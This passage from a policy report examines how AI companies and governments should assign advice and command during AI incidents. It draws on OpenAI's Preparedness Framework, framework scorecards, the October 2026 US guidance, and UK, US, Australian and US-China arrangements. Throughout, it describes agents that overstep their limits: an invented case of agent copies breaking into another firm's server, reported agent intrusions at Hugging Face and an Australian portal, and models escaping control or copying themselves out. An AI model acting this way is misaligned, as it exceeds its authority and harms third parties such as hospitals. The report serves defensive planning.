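OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which deals with risks of severe harm from its models, separates advice from decision in broadly the same way as the British system. A Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks, and the company's leadership makes the decisions. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

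The normal process is for releases. Staff test a new model and report on its dangerous capabilities, and the group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board can reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand information.

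OpenAI states that its leadership may decide without its advisory group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster" a decision by withholding advice. This is useful in an emergency, because the chief executive can stop a training run while the group is still assembling. But the same rule would let the chief executive release a model, or leave one running, without the group's view. A safer rule would let the leadership stop an activity without advice but require a written assessment before it lets a suspect activity continue.

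The group is also less independent than SAGE. Its members are OpenAI leaders appointed by the company's leadership for one-year terms, and its chair makes the final decision when one is needed. The group also oversees how well the company carries out the framework, so finding the safeguards inadequate may reflect badly on its own oversight. The framework does contain some protections: the company documents the group's decisions and reasoning, employees can request a summary of its recommendations, subject to limits for sensitive material, and the group may seek outside expert opinion.

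OpenAI can ask the group to process a report urgently through a "fast-track" route if a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, for example because the company's understanding of a model's safety has changed. The chair should also coordinate with the leadership on any immediate reaction. The provision sets no deadline, names no substitute for an absent chair, and does not specify which employees can start the process.

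The fast track also depends on someone having a report for the group to process, but on Sunday morning the engineer has only an odd traffic log and a suspicion. Elsewhere, the framework requires security staff to be on call at all hours, but it does not describe how they would bring a concern to the group. The break-in at the software firm might not qualify anyway, because its harm falls far short of thousands of deaths. A company that adopted this framework alone would have a good procedure for deciding whether to release a model, but only a rough outline of one for responding to an incident.

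Other OpenAI documents may fill part of the gap. In May 2026 the company announced a Frontier Governance Framework, which covers incident response among other legal obligations (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks.

Rehearsing an emergency procedure matters as much as writing it down. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which created the advisory group, made that group responsible for maintaining a fast-track process for emergencies and the company's preparedness team responsible for safety drills. The 2025 version "deprioritizes" the drills in favour of continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming can reveal whether an agent can escape from a test machine, but it doesn't test whether the group's chair can be reached at a weekend.

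Some of this may soon be out of date, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The basic structure was still in place in November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to use inside the company and another before public release. The advisory group "may" review the resulting judgements, and the board's committee may oversee them. Depending on how the company applies "may", the group could see every difficult case or only those somebody chooses to send it.

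The group also depends on the staff who prepare its evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over one such team. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that it still exists. An organisation chart with an advisory group at the top does not show whether the staff who prepare its evidence can report unwelcome results without harming their careers.

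### How company frameworks compare

OpenAI's written division of roles is fairly clear by industry standards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent.

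The companies differed most on governance, which includes decision-making, advice, audit and the board's role. The median governance score was 20 per cent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75 per cent. The low scores are therefore hard to blame on unsolved science, and steps such as naming the person who can stop a training run need no research breakthrough.

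Stelling and colleagues checked whether twelve companies had an executive risk officer, a senior person whose main job is to manage risk. Anthropic scored 75 per cent because its framework documented a similar position in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25 per cent because they mentioned a related role without describing it properly. The median score was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who check whether staff follow the company's own rules.

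In an incident, such an officer could serve as the deputy who accepts risk or head the advisory body, but one person should not do both. An officer who has accepted the risk of leaving thirty-nine copies running has the same reason to defend that choice as the head of security had.

Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who has the final decision or a veto over important actions such as pausing development. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for such steps. This seems to conflict with *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026), which credits the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with firm commitments and named decision bodies. The two findings can both be right, because a framework can name the committee that reviews a release without specifying who prevails when the committee and the chief executive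 disagree.

The scores call for some caution because Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, which may be better or worse than what a company does. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and their benchmark comes from earlier work on which one of them was lead author. A low score is therefore good evidence that outsiders cannot tell from the document how a company would decide, but weaker evidence that its staff do not know.

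Mengesha identifies a different gap in company policies, which concentrate on preventing harm through tests and conditions for release and give much less attention to coordinating a response when prevention fails. He gives the example of a model that copies itself out of the company's control but cannot improve itself further. It is unclear how dangerous such a model is, and the policies contain no explicit trigger or procedure for it. The advisory group could discuss the danger, but nobody would know in advance what action should follow from its conclusion.

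### Readiness and sign-off in the October 2026 guidance

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA addresses some of these gaps with ten voluntary practices, arranged in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Many of them concern technical safeguards, such as restricting what an agent can reach and protecting the systems that monitor it. Others concern who is responsible for preparation, checking and sign-off.

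National Law Review lists four readiness measures: severity scoring, drills, outside auditors and channels for other people to report problems. The reporting channels are easy to overlook. If the software firm notices the strange login first, its staff need a telephone number that reaches the incident commander, not a customer-service form. The agencies have left the severity scale to future work, so each company must write its own, and two companies may score the same break-in very differently.

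Drills also have support from practitioners. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop discussed tabletop exercises, in which responders talk through an invented agent failure. This makes OpenAI's 2025 decision to give drills less priority look harder to defend.

The agencies also call for shutdown policies. The Vanguard USA reports that these should cover unintended activity, failures of control, and monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering. Including monitors makes sense because a broken monitor does not prove that an agent has misbehaved, and researchers could argue for hours that their run should continue if the executive had not settled the question in advance. The guidance also recommends pausing similar agents and investigating whether they took part. In the invented case, this would apply immediately to the other thirty-nine copies.

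Senior leaders carry the final responsibility. They should arrange a structured risk assessment before a training run, test or release, and allow the work to start or resume only if they find the risk acceptable. After an incident, the company should document its decision to recover and the risk it has accepted. An executive who has signed these records cannot easily claim later that the engineers never explained the danger.

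A signature can also become a formality. One assessment may cover several runs, which saves time but could let an executive approve a month's work based on a summary. "Satisfied" is also a loose standard, since a leader who tolerates more risk will be satisfied sooner. The sign-off can mean more if the advisory body writes its own statement of the risk and attaches it, and the executive adds a sentence explaining any disagreement.

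The guidance is new, so nobody can yet show that companies that follow it handle incidents better. ExecutiveGov reports that the agencies based it on NIST's established recommendations for cybersecurity incidents and on the government institute's experience of testing frontier models. The Coalition for Secure AI built its framework around the same NIST recommendations, so a company can add the new practices to its existing security plan.

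### The company's conflict of interest

An AI company usually has the best evidence about an incident in its own systems, because it holds the logs and the weights and can rerun the model to test an explanation. It usually also has the most to lose from an honest reading of that evidence. If the explanation is embarrassing, the company may lose a training run, a product launch and a lawsuit. Assigning roles carefully reduces the pressure on individual employees but doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because they all still work for the company.

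Mengesha argues that companies have a structural reason to invest too little in preparing for failure, because a company that slows down bears the burden itself while the benefit spreads across society. Companies also have reason to keep their commitments vague, because a precise trigger limits how they can respond to competitors and regulators. California law may unintentionally encourage this vagueness, since a company that commits to less has fewer commitments it can be fined for breaking. Stelling and colleagues explain that the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear.

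OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are evidence that commercial pressure does not always prevail. The company paused some training, accepted what it described as significant costs and delays to its research, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards. But these decisions followed a public incident, and most of what outsiders know about the reasons for them comes from OpenAI.

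A stronger internal structure is the cheapest remedy. The board, rather than the chief executive, could appoint the advisory body's chair and approve any dismissal, and internal auditors could check whether the assessments reached the board unchanged. This would protect an adviser who gave unwelcome advice, but would help little if the directors cared mainly about the next launch.

Outside auditors have less to lose from reporting bad news. The October guidance recommends that they examine how a company controls and monitors agents and detects incidents. Auditors can discover in March that only one person knows how to stop a certain type of training run, but they probably won't be available when that person is needed in June. If the company chooses and pays them, they may also want their contract renewed.

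Outside evaluators embedded in an AI company could be present when an incident happens. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed to having such evaluators work inside his company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. It is unclear whether any have started work under these pledges, so a response plan should not yet count on them.

If outside evaluators do start advising during incidents, their value will depend on what they can see and whom they can tell. An evaluator who can read the original logs could tell the chief executive within an hour that the company's own assessment is too optimistic, while one who sees only prepared summaries will mostly repeat the company's view and make it look independent. The evaluators would also need permission to take a serious disagreement to the board, and to a public authority if the board does nothing. They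 should remain advisers, because letting an outsider order a shutdown would blur the accountability that separating advice from command is meant to protect.

Even good terms leave some difficulties. Evaluators who spend a year beside the same engineers may come to share their assumptions, and rotating them would lose some of the knowledge that makes them useful. Few people have the necessary skills, and many of those who do may have worked for one of the companies or hope to. The evaluators' access also creates a security risk, because they would see material that thieves want.

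Mengesha proposes that developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies file plans with a public registry before an incident. Each plan would state what would make the organisation act, what it would do and what resources it had committed. This remedy would not depend on anyone being on site. The registry would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and a company might forfeit a bond if it failed to act when its own conditions were met. Only the relevant organisations and the authority would need to see the details, which would limit what an attacker could learn.

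Such a registry would make it harder for a chief executive to redefine the danger during an incident. It might also encourage unambitious plans, because a company with money at stake will prefer conditions that are unlikely to be met. To counter this, Mengesha proposes that the registry score the quality of each plan, but no such registry exists for AI, and the scorers would need to understand the companies' systems well enough to recognise a deliberately unambitious plan.

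None of these arrangements gives the hospitals a say in how much risk they bear. An embedded evaluator can tell the chief executive that leaving the copies running would endanger the hospitals, and a filed plan can be used afterwards to show that the company broke its commitments. If the chief executive still refuses to stop the copies, only someone with authority over the company can overrule the decision.

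## Advice and command in government

If the chief executive in the invented case refuses to stop the forty copies, a government may have to decide whether to overrule the company. It will decide badly unless it has already settled which department leads, who gives that department technical advice, and what it may order a company to do. Britain's crisis rules cover every kind of emergency and the United States has detailed rules for cyberattacks, but both leave gaps when a company's AI model causes the harm.

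### When the state takes over

The state seldom takes over an incident all at once. The AI company keeps running its own machines, because civil servants don't know how to, while ministers take the decisions that the company has no right or no power to take. On Sunday morning there may be no such decisions to take. If the software firm closes the stolen account by noon and every hospital keeps its records, the government needs only a report. If hospitals start losing appointments, someone has to decide where to send patients and whether other AI companies must check their own test machines, and the AI company's chief executive can't order either. The state may also have to step in if the company could stop the harm but won't.

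The UK Government's *Amber Book* sorts emergencies into three levels by their effects and how hard they are to manage. The thresholds are only indicative. The last column of the table applies them to the invented case.

| Level | When it applies | Who leads | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Minor effects, with little disruption beyond the area | Emergency services, councils and NHS bodies | One hospital loses its appointment list and uses paper for a day |
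| Lead department | Severe effects on one sector, or wider effects that local responders cannot manage alone | The department responsible for the risk | Hospitals in several regions cannot see their appointments |
| COBR | National effects that spread between sectors, or an event very different from existing plans | Ministers decide together; the Cabinet Office coordinates | The agents have also disrupted banks and ambulance services |

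A response can move up or down these levels. Severe or complicated effects push it up, as do public scrutiny and context, such as a hostile state interfering in an election. There are also steps in between. A government liaison officer may join a local response to pass information to and from central government, and COBR may coordinate departments or direct the response itself.

None of the thresholds requires officials to know the cause first. The legal definition of an emergency also includes events that may cause serious damage, so ministers need not wait until damage has occurred, such as a hospital losing its records.

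### Local decisions about a worldwide model

The British system leaves each decision at the lowest suitable level and puts coordination at the highest level necessary. This works well for handling the effects of an AI incident, because a hospital manager in Leeds, unlike a minister, knows which clinics can run on paper and which patients can't wait.

The principle of responding at the lowest level able to act suits the source of an AI incident less well than its local effects. A developer may serve one model worldwide from a few data centres, perhaps none of them in Britain. No council or hospital can stop that model, however well its staff know their own area. The lowest level that can is the developer or its cloud provider or, if both refuse, a national government, possibly a foreign one.

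Local reporting could also hide the scale of the problem. Suppose the agents have altered a few records at each of sixty hospitals. Each hospital sees a minor fault and corrects it, and none has a reason to alert central government. The evidence that connects the sixty faults is in the developer's logs. A plan for AI incidents therefore needs a way for the developer to report directly to central government, without waiting for local responders to report serious damage.

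*The Amber Book* allows for central government to be involved immediately in some emergencies, such as terrorist attacks, and lists the rarity of an event among the reasons for activating COBR. Britain's first serious AI incident would probably qualify for that reason, but later ones might not, and ministers can't meet every time an AI agent acts outside its instructions. It would be sensible for local responders and the department for each sector to handle the effects, and for one national team to make decisions about the model itself from the start.

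This division rests on argument, because there is no public record of COBR handling an AI incident of this kind. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) gives examples of crises in the previous year where COBR's structures supported the response. The examples include storms, terrorist attacks and a hantavirus outbreak, but no AI incident.

### The lead department in Britain

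The national team would normally belong to a lead government department, usually the one that already makes policy on the risk. For example, the Treasury leads if something disrupts financial services. The lead department writes the plan for the particular emergency, coordinates the other departments and answers to Parliament.

No public document appears to give any department the lead role for AI incidents. The UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, last updated in August 2023, names leads for 46 types of emergency, none of them an AI incident. There could still be an unpublished lead, because the government left out a few risks on national security grounds.

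The list groups most kinds of disruption by the sector affected. If an incident disrupts hospital appointments in England, the Department of Health and Social Care leads, whether the cause is a criminal, a faulty update or an AI agent. If the same AI agent also disrupts bank payments, the Treasury leads on those. Both departments could be working on the consequences while nobody is responsible for getting the model stopped.

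In early 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was the obvious candidate for that job. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in February that DSIT's register of AI risks included loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But he said that the 2025 National Risk Register, the public version of the government's classified risk assessment, treated AI as a chronic risk.

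That label affects how departments prepare. For each acute risk in the register, a lead department assesses the likelihood and impact over the next two to five years, and the government publishes a reasonable worst case for planners to use. Chronic risks are longer-term pressures, which the government analyses separately. "Chronic" fits AI's gradual effects on jobs or public trust, but not a sudden incident such as forty agents breaking into other people's servers. The register's 2026 edition added entries for disruption to the criminal justice system and accidental damage to the gas network, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

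Responsibilities have also moved since Jarvis's answer. By September 2026 Kanishka Narayan was Minister for AI in both the Cabinet Office and a newly named business and science department. The chair of the House of Commons science committee asked him in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), what reporting requirements applied to incidents such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and whether he thought them adequate. Narayan's Cabinet Office post might help connect AI specialists with COBR, but splitting his role between two departments could also leave each expecting the other to lead.

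If it is unclear which department should lead, the Cabinet Office coordinates the response while advising the Prime Minister's Office on which to choose. This is a reasonable fallback, but the chosen department may first have to find out whom to contact at the AI company. The Cabinet Office planned to publish new guidance for lead departments in autumn 2026, and naming an AI lead there would take very little effort. The lead could still change later, as it does after a flood, when responsibility passes from the environment department to the local government department. In the invented case, the AI lead might hand over to the health department once the agents have stopped and only the hospitals' records need repair.

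### Technical advice and the AI Security Institute

Lead departments must plan how to get timely scientific advice from agencies, other departments and outside experts. If an incident reaches COBR, ministers can also call on SAGE. For advice on AI, the natural place to start is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models and employs people who can read an agent's logs.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as a research organisation that informs governments, which is a different role from being on call in a crisis. When a parliamentarian asked how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control, Narayan's reply of March 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, described AISI's research and a programme that funds similar work elsewhere, but mentioned no crisis mechanism. The government may have unpublished plans, but outsiders have no good reason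 to assume that anyone at AISI would be available at night or on a weekend.

A short written agreement could settle most of this by naming the officials who may call AISI out of hours and requiring AISI to send its assessment, including any doubts, to the lead department. AISI would also need to agree with developers in advance how its staff will see logs, because earlier test results won't show what copies of a model did during an incident. Ministers would still decide whether to order a stop.

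Ministers would also need a second source of advice, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) runs powerful agents itself. AISI has reported on an incident during one of its own tests, which ran seven models on two simulated networks. If the agents in the invented case had come from such a test, AISI's staff would have had the best evidence and an obvious interest in how ministers interpreted it. The National Cyber Security Centre or another country's AI institute could check their account.

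A regulator would face a related problem if it told the company how to shut down its agents and later had to judge whether the company had acted properly, because it would partly be judging its own advice. *The Amber Book* covers this conflict in general terms. It protects regulators' independence, and where that independence prevents a body from doing everything a lead must do, the Cabinet Office looks for another lead.

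### Powers over AI companies

Even with a clear lead and good advice, British ministers might only be able to ask a company to act. The House of Lords Library states that the UK has no legislation specific to AI. Existing laws apply to AI according to how people use it, alongside principles that have no legal force.

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed adding emergency powers to the government's planned AI bill. The Centre argued that the government lacked the powers to intervene in a crisis, as Gevao reports in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon. It called the current safeguards, which rely heavily on voluntary commitments from AI companies, "imperfect and fragile".

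The first power the Centre proposed would let the government obtain information from AI companies. In the invented case, officials could demand the logs and a list of every machine running the copies. Another power would let ministers give a company orders, for example to disconnect all forty copies and save their memory. If this was not enough, ministers could restrict access to the model. The Centre also wanted companies to report serious incidents and take part in regular exercises.

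Ministers can already make temporary regulations in the most serious emergencies under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, and disruption to health services can qualify. But the need must be urgent, existing law must be inadequate or too slow, and the regulations expire within 30 days. Officials would find it hard to draft good rules for an unfamiliar technology in a few hours, and harder still to enforce them against a developer with no staff or machines in Britain. A review of the Act is due to report in March 2027.

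As introduced in November 2025, the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators of essential services, data centres and some technology suppliers to notify the authorities of a significant cyber incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72. If the same deadline applied to AI developers, the engineer's company would have until four on Monday morning to give its first notice, and the stolen password could keep working until then. A better rule would require the company to warn the victim and the government as soon as it confirms a breach, with 24 hours as the outer limit.

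In June 2026 the Trump administration issued a single order telling Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) attributes the order to the Commerce Department, which administers many of the country's export controls. The Associated Press called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models (*Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

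The order is the closest real test of the Centre's proposals, although it concerned a feared weakness rather than an incident under way. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to bypass a safeguard, which might let people use Fable 5 to find flaws in software. The company said it had received only spoken evidence of a narrow weakness. It disagreed that this justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, but complied. Although the order covered only foreign nationals, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone.

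The case suggests that a government with a usable legal power can act very quickly. A British parliamentarian, quoted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, said that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply. The case also supports several objections to such powers.

Officials may order an unnecessary shutdown, which could harm people who depend on the model. A law could reduce this risk by requiring a written technical assessment, even if only a page long, before any order that withdraws a model from the public. The law could still let ministers order a brief pause without an assessment.

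A government might also use emergency powers against a company it dislikes. Earlier in 2026, the US government had put Anthropic on a supply chain blacklist for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That dispute may have had nothing to do with the June order, but it was hard for anyone outside government to judge because, according to the company, officials had given it no specific details of their concern. Orders that expire after a few days unless a court or Parliament confirms them would be harder to abuse.

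Companies might also report less. If an honest report could lead to a shutdown within hours, a chief executive may decide to wait until the facts are clearer. This is a serious objection to combining voluntary reporting with strong powers. A legal duty to report would help, particularly if reporting late harmed the company more than reporting early.

Restricting access in Britain would also do little about agents running in another country. It could stop British customers from using the model, but the forty copies in the invented case have no customers. The information power would be more useful if the company does enough business in Britain to have a reason to obey.

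In his March 2026 reply, Narayan said the government would legislate where there was evidence of serious gaps. Waiting for evidence is reasonable for most regulation, since premature rules can lock in bad ideas. The case for waiting is weaker for emergency powers, because the clearest evidence of a gap would be an incident in which ministers needed a power and didn't have it. The power to obtain information is the easiest to justify in advance, because using it doesn't interrupt anyone's service. Powers to direct companies and restrict models need tighter limits.

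### Shared responsibilities in the United States

The United States divides the response to a significant cyber incident by function rather than naming one lead department. Under Presidential Policy Directive 41, which Barack Obama issued in 2016, an incident is significant if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to, for example, national security, the economy or public health. The Justice Department, mainly through the FBI, investigates who is responsible. The Department of Homeland Security, now mainly through CISA, helps victims protect and restore their systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence support. A joint group brings the agencies together and can include the companies involved.

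These rules would serve the software firm well, because CISA could help it secure its server and warn others. They would suit the AI company less well, because it is neither a victim nor an ordinary attacker. FBI agents would look for a person behind the break-in and might find none. The directive names no agency to work out whether the other thirty-nine copies are dangerous. CAISI, the government's AI institute, could do that work, but it did not exist when the directive was issued in 2016.

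NIST's planned revision of its incident-response guidance should help responders with their methods. Besides treating cyberattacks and AI malfunctions separately, NIST plans to advise on logging and on tracing what an AI system did, according to MeriTalk. Participants in NIST's workshop saw a conflict between keeping prompts and records of tool use for investigators and protecting the private information in them. An expert group will discuss how to monitor and contain AI agents. NIST has set no deadlines for this work, and guidance for responders can't give an agency legal authority over a company.

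In October 2026 Donald Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which might settle the question of authority. It brings together Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says the group's charter includes a review of how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other AI incidents. The group will recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing law. Its report on AI's risks and the government's role is due within 120 days, probably around early February 2027.

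So far, Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" has only the power to recommend. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, Trump's announcement gave no indication of the group's authority, and the White House had released nothing giving it a role in enforcing the safety accord that six technology companies signed in September. Its members keep the powers of their own offices, but none of them runs CISA or the Commerce Department. If the engineer's company called Washington tomorrow, the Force would have no published power to order the copies stopped. It could do the most good by recommending which agency should have that power, and by only advising in a crisis unless the president gives it a clear command role.

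### Cyber plans and AI incidents in Australia

Australia's National AI Plan commits the government to handling AI incidents through its existing crisis framework, which assigns leaders and plans to particular hazards. In *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, published by Open Forum, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the policy charity Good Ancestors argue that none of the listed hazards fits AI incidents. They expect officials to fall back on the arrangements for cyber incidents, under which the cybersecurity minister leads and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates.

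Australia defines cyber incidents as those that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A model could guide someone through making a biological weapon without affecting any of these. The cyber plan would still bring in people who can trace an intruder and restore a network, but it might not bring in those who could explain or restrict the model. Grundy and Sadler want developers, data centre operators, AI safety experts and AI institutes to meet the government's crisis coordinators before a crisis. They also want agreement on who can authorise measures such as restricting a model, and on what will happen to essential services that depend on it.

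The argument is strong for the biological example but weaker for a break-in. The software firm in the invented case needs a cyber team first, and it would be wasteful to build a separate organisation that would have to call in the same team. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, which is the kind of event a cyber plan covers. But a cyber team could fix the portal's weakness without finding out whether other copies of the agent were still active. Australia could keep its cyber plan and add a rule that officials also call the developer and an AI specialist whenever an AI agent may be the source.

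A new plan might also expose gaps in the law. Grundy and Sadler point out that Australia's rules for critical infrastructure don't treat advanced AI computing as a distinct source of risk. They recommend a review to make sure the scheme, which includes emergency assistance, covers large providers of this computing.

### Incidents that cross borders

The health portal example also shows why a national plan isn't enough. The harm was in Australia, but the developer that could examine and change the model was in the United States. Grundy and Sadler therefore want Australia's defence and diplomatic channels to include practical contacts for AI incidents, especially in the United States.

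A protocol between friendly governments could be short. Each side would name an office staffed at all hours and describe the events it will report. They would agree how the receiving government may use what it learns, because a developer won't want details of a weakness passed to its competitors. They should also settle whether one government can ask the other to have a model stopped, and which official will consider the request. Without a protocol, a British health minister might spend Sunday afternoon finding out which American agency can help while the AI agents continue to run. These suggestions rest on argument and on practice in other kinds of emergency, since there is no published case of such a protocol being used for AI.

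On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The two countries also agreed to hold a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to meet again by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The White House didn't say when the channel would open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) added that it remained unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what information each side would share.

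Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to tell each other about, and probably assign technical staff to the work. He thought a likely trigger for notification would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom VOA also interviewed, expected notification only for more serious incidents, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

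Under Triolo's trigger, the engineer's company might set off a call as soon as it found that an agent had entered a Chinese server, whereas under Chan's the two governments might not talk until patients were at risk. Triolo's lower threshold would give earlier warning but more false alarms, and officials on both sides could reasonably worry about revealing weaknesses to a competitor. Triolo thought the channel would last only if both sides protected such information. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, said that an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders. Technical staff would then have only minutes to brief the leaders.

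On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China had begun the dialogue and were establishing a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development.

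Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thought that the summit's limited results might be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow. A warning channel requires much less of the two governments than joint regulation, which may be why they could agree to it. But a government can only pass on what it knows, so if the engineer's company hasn't told US officials about the break-in, they can't warn China.

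## Getting advice to commanders and decisions back

After a company or government has settled who advises and who decides, the two groups still have to communicate under pressure. In the invented case, at half past five on Sunday morning, the chief executive wants to know how bad the break-in is, and six advisers have thousands of lines of logs and no agreed view. A repeated cycle of questions, answers and decisions gives each side a definite job. Support for this approach comes from emergency management and from reasoning, since nobody has yet tested it in an AI incident.

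### The question-and-answer cycle

Each round of the cycle has four steps.

1. Command asks a question that names the decision it will inform, the period it covers and the deadline.
2. The advisory body answers in writing by the deadline and marks what it does not know.
3. Command decides, and records what it decided and why.
4. The liaison, a named person who carries messages between the two, takes the decision and the reasons back to the advisers along with the next question.

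The advisers could spend all day on "How bad is it?" A better question would be: "If the other thirty-nine copies run for another 24 hours, how likely is it that they cause serious harm outside the company, and what could we do about it? Please answer by half past six." The liaison should check the wording with both sides before anyone starts work, because a misunderstood question can waste an hour.

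People in a hurry will be tempted to skip the last step, which is telling the advisers what was decided and why. The behavioural scientists who felt that their pandemic advice had vanished did not get this feedback. It also lets advisers correct mistakes. If the chief executive leaves the copies running because "the advisers put the risk at 2 per cent", the advisers can reply at once that 2 per cent was only the lower end of their range.

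Advisers can also start a round themselves. Under the UK Government's guidance on SAGE, a local advice cell in Wales answers its commanders' questions and also helps them set their objectives. In the invented case, the advisers might tell the chief executive that the other copies matter less than a program the first copy may have left on the software firm's server.

Command should not ask the advisers to confirm a decision it has already made, or phone one of them for a quicker answer. It can send back an answer that is unclear, but should not reject one because it is unwelcome. The advisers should not hold an answer past the deadline to improve it, or leave out an option they dislike. They can say which option would best protect the hospitals, but the chief executive decides whether that protection is worth three weeks of work.

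Early rounds may take half an hour and later ones a day. Some harms spread too fast for even a short round, so command has to approve certain actions in advance.

### What an answer should contain

The SAGE guidance lists what ministers are likely to need from scientists. Advisers should describe how the emergency might develop, how likely each scenario is and what its effects would be. They should set out the options, including other people's proposals, with the advantages, drawbacks and practical limits of each. They should state how far the experts agree, what they disagree about, how uncertain they are and why.

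Disagreement and uncertainty need separate entries because advisers can all agree that they don't know something. The example answer below follows the guidance and adds a line at the top for what the advisers have observed.

| Part of the answer | What the advisers write at 06:30 |
|---|---|
| Observations | One copy logged in to the software firm's server at about 22:00 and stayed connected for six hours. We have stopped it. Thirty-nine copies are still running. |
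| How events may develop | The other copies will probably finish their tasks without harming anyone. At worst, they could disrupt a service that hospitals depend on. We put the chance of serious outside harm in the next 24 hours at 2% to 15%. |
| Options and their limits | Shutting down all thirty-nine would end their activity but lose three weeks' work. Cutting their network connection would keep most of the work, but we have not confirmed that every copy would respond. Neither step would remove anything the first copy left on the firm's server. |
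| Degree of consensus | We all agree on the observations. Four of us put the chance of serious harm near 2%, and two near 15%. |
| Source of disagreement | The four think the first copy strayed because its task mentioned appointment software. The two point out that all forty copies had the same access and similar instructions. |
| Uncertainty and its cause | High. We have not read the connection logs of eleven copies. That will take an hour and should show which estimate is closer. |

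The answer does not tell the chief executive what to do, and it takes about two minutes to read. The four-to-two split is useful to know, but it does not settle the question, because the two may be right. When the advisers update their answer, they should mark what has changed. The UK Government recommends this for SAGE's situation reports, usually with new information in red.

An emergency that lasts for weeks needs longer documents. SAGE wrote papers on possible scenarios during the 2009 flu pandemic and the 2010 volcanic ash disruption, so that departments could prepare for several outcomes at once.

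### When to stop

The chief executive now has to weigh a certain loss against a possible one. The advisers estimate the probability *p* that serious harm will follow if the copies keep running, and describe the harm *H* that a stop would avoid. Command decides how to value *H* and the cost *C* of stopping. On average, stopping is the cheaper choice when

*p* × *H* > *C*

Suppose that stopping the copies for good would cost the company $12 million and would avoid harm that command values at $300 million. The threshold is 12 ÷ 300, or 4 per cent. If the advisers put the probability of that harm above 4 per cent, command should stop the copies.

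The threshold also determines how precise the advice needs to be. The advisers don't need to argue over whether the probability is 15 or 20 per cent, because the copies should stop in either case. But they should write down their estimate before they hear the threshold. Otherwise an adviser who wants the copies stopped may settle on 5 per cent because it meets the threshold.

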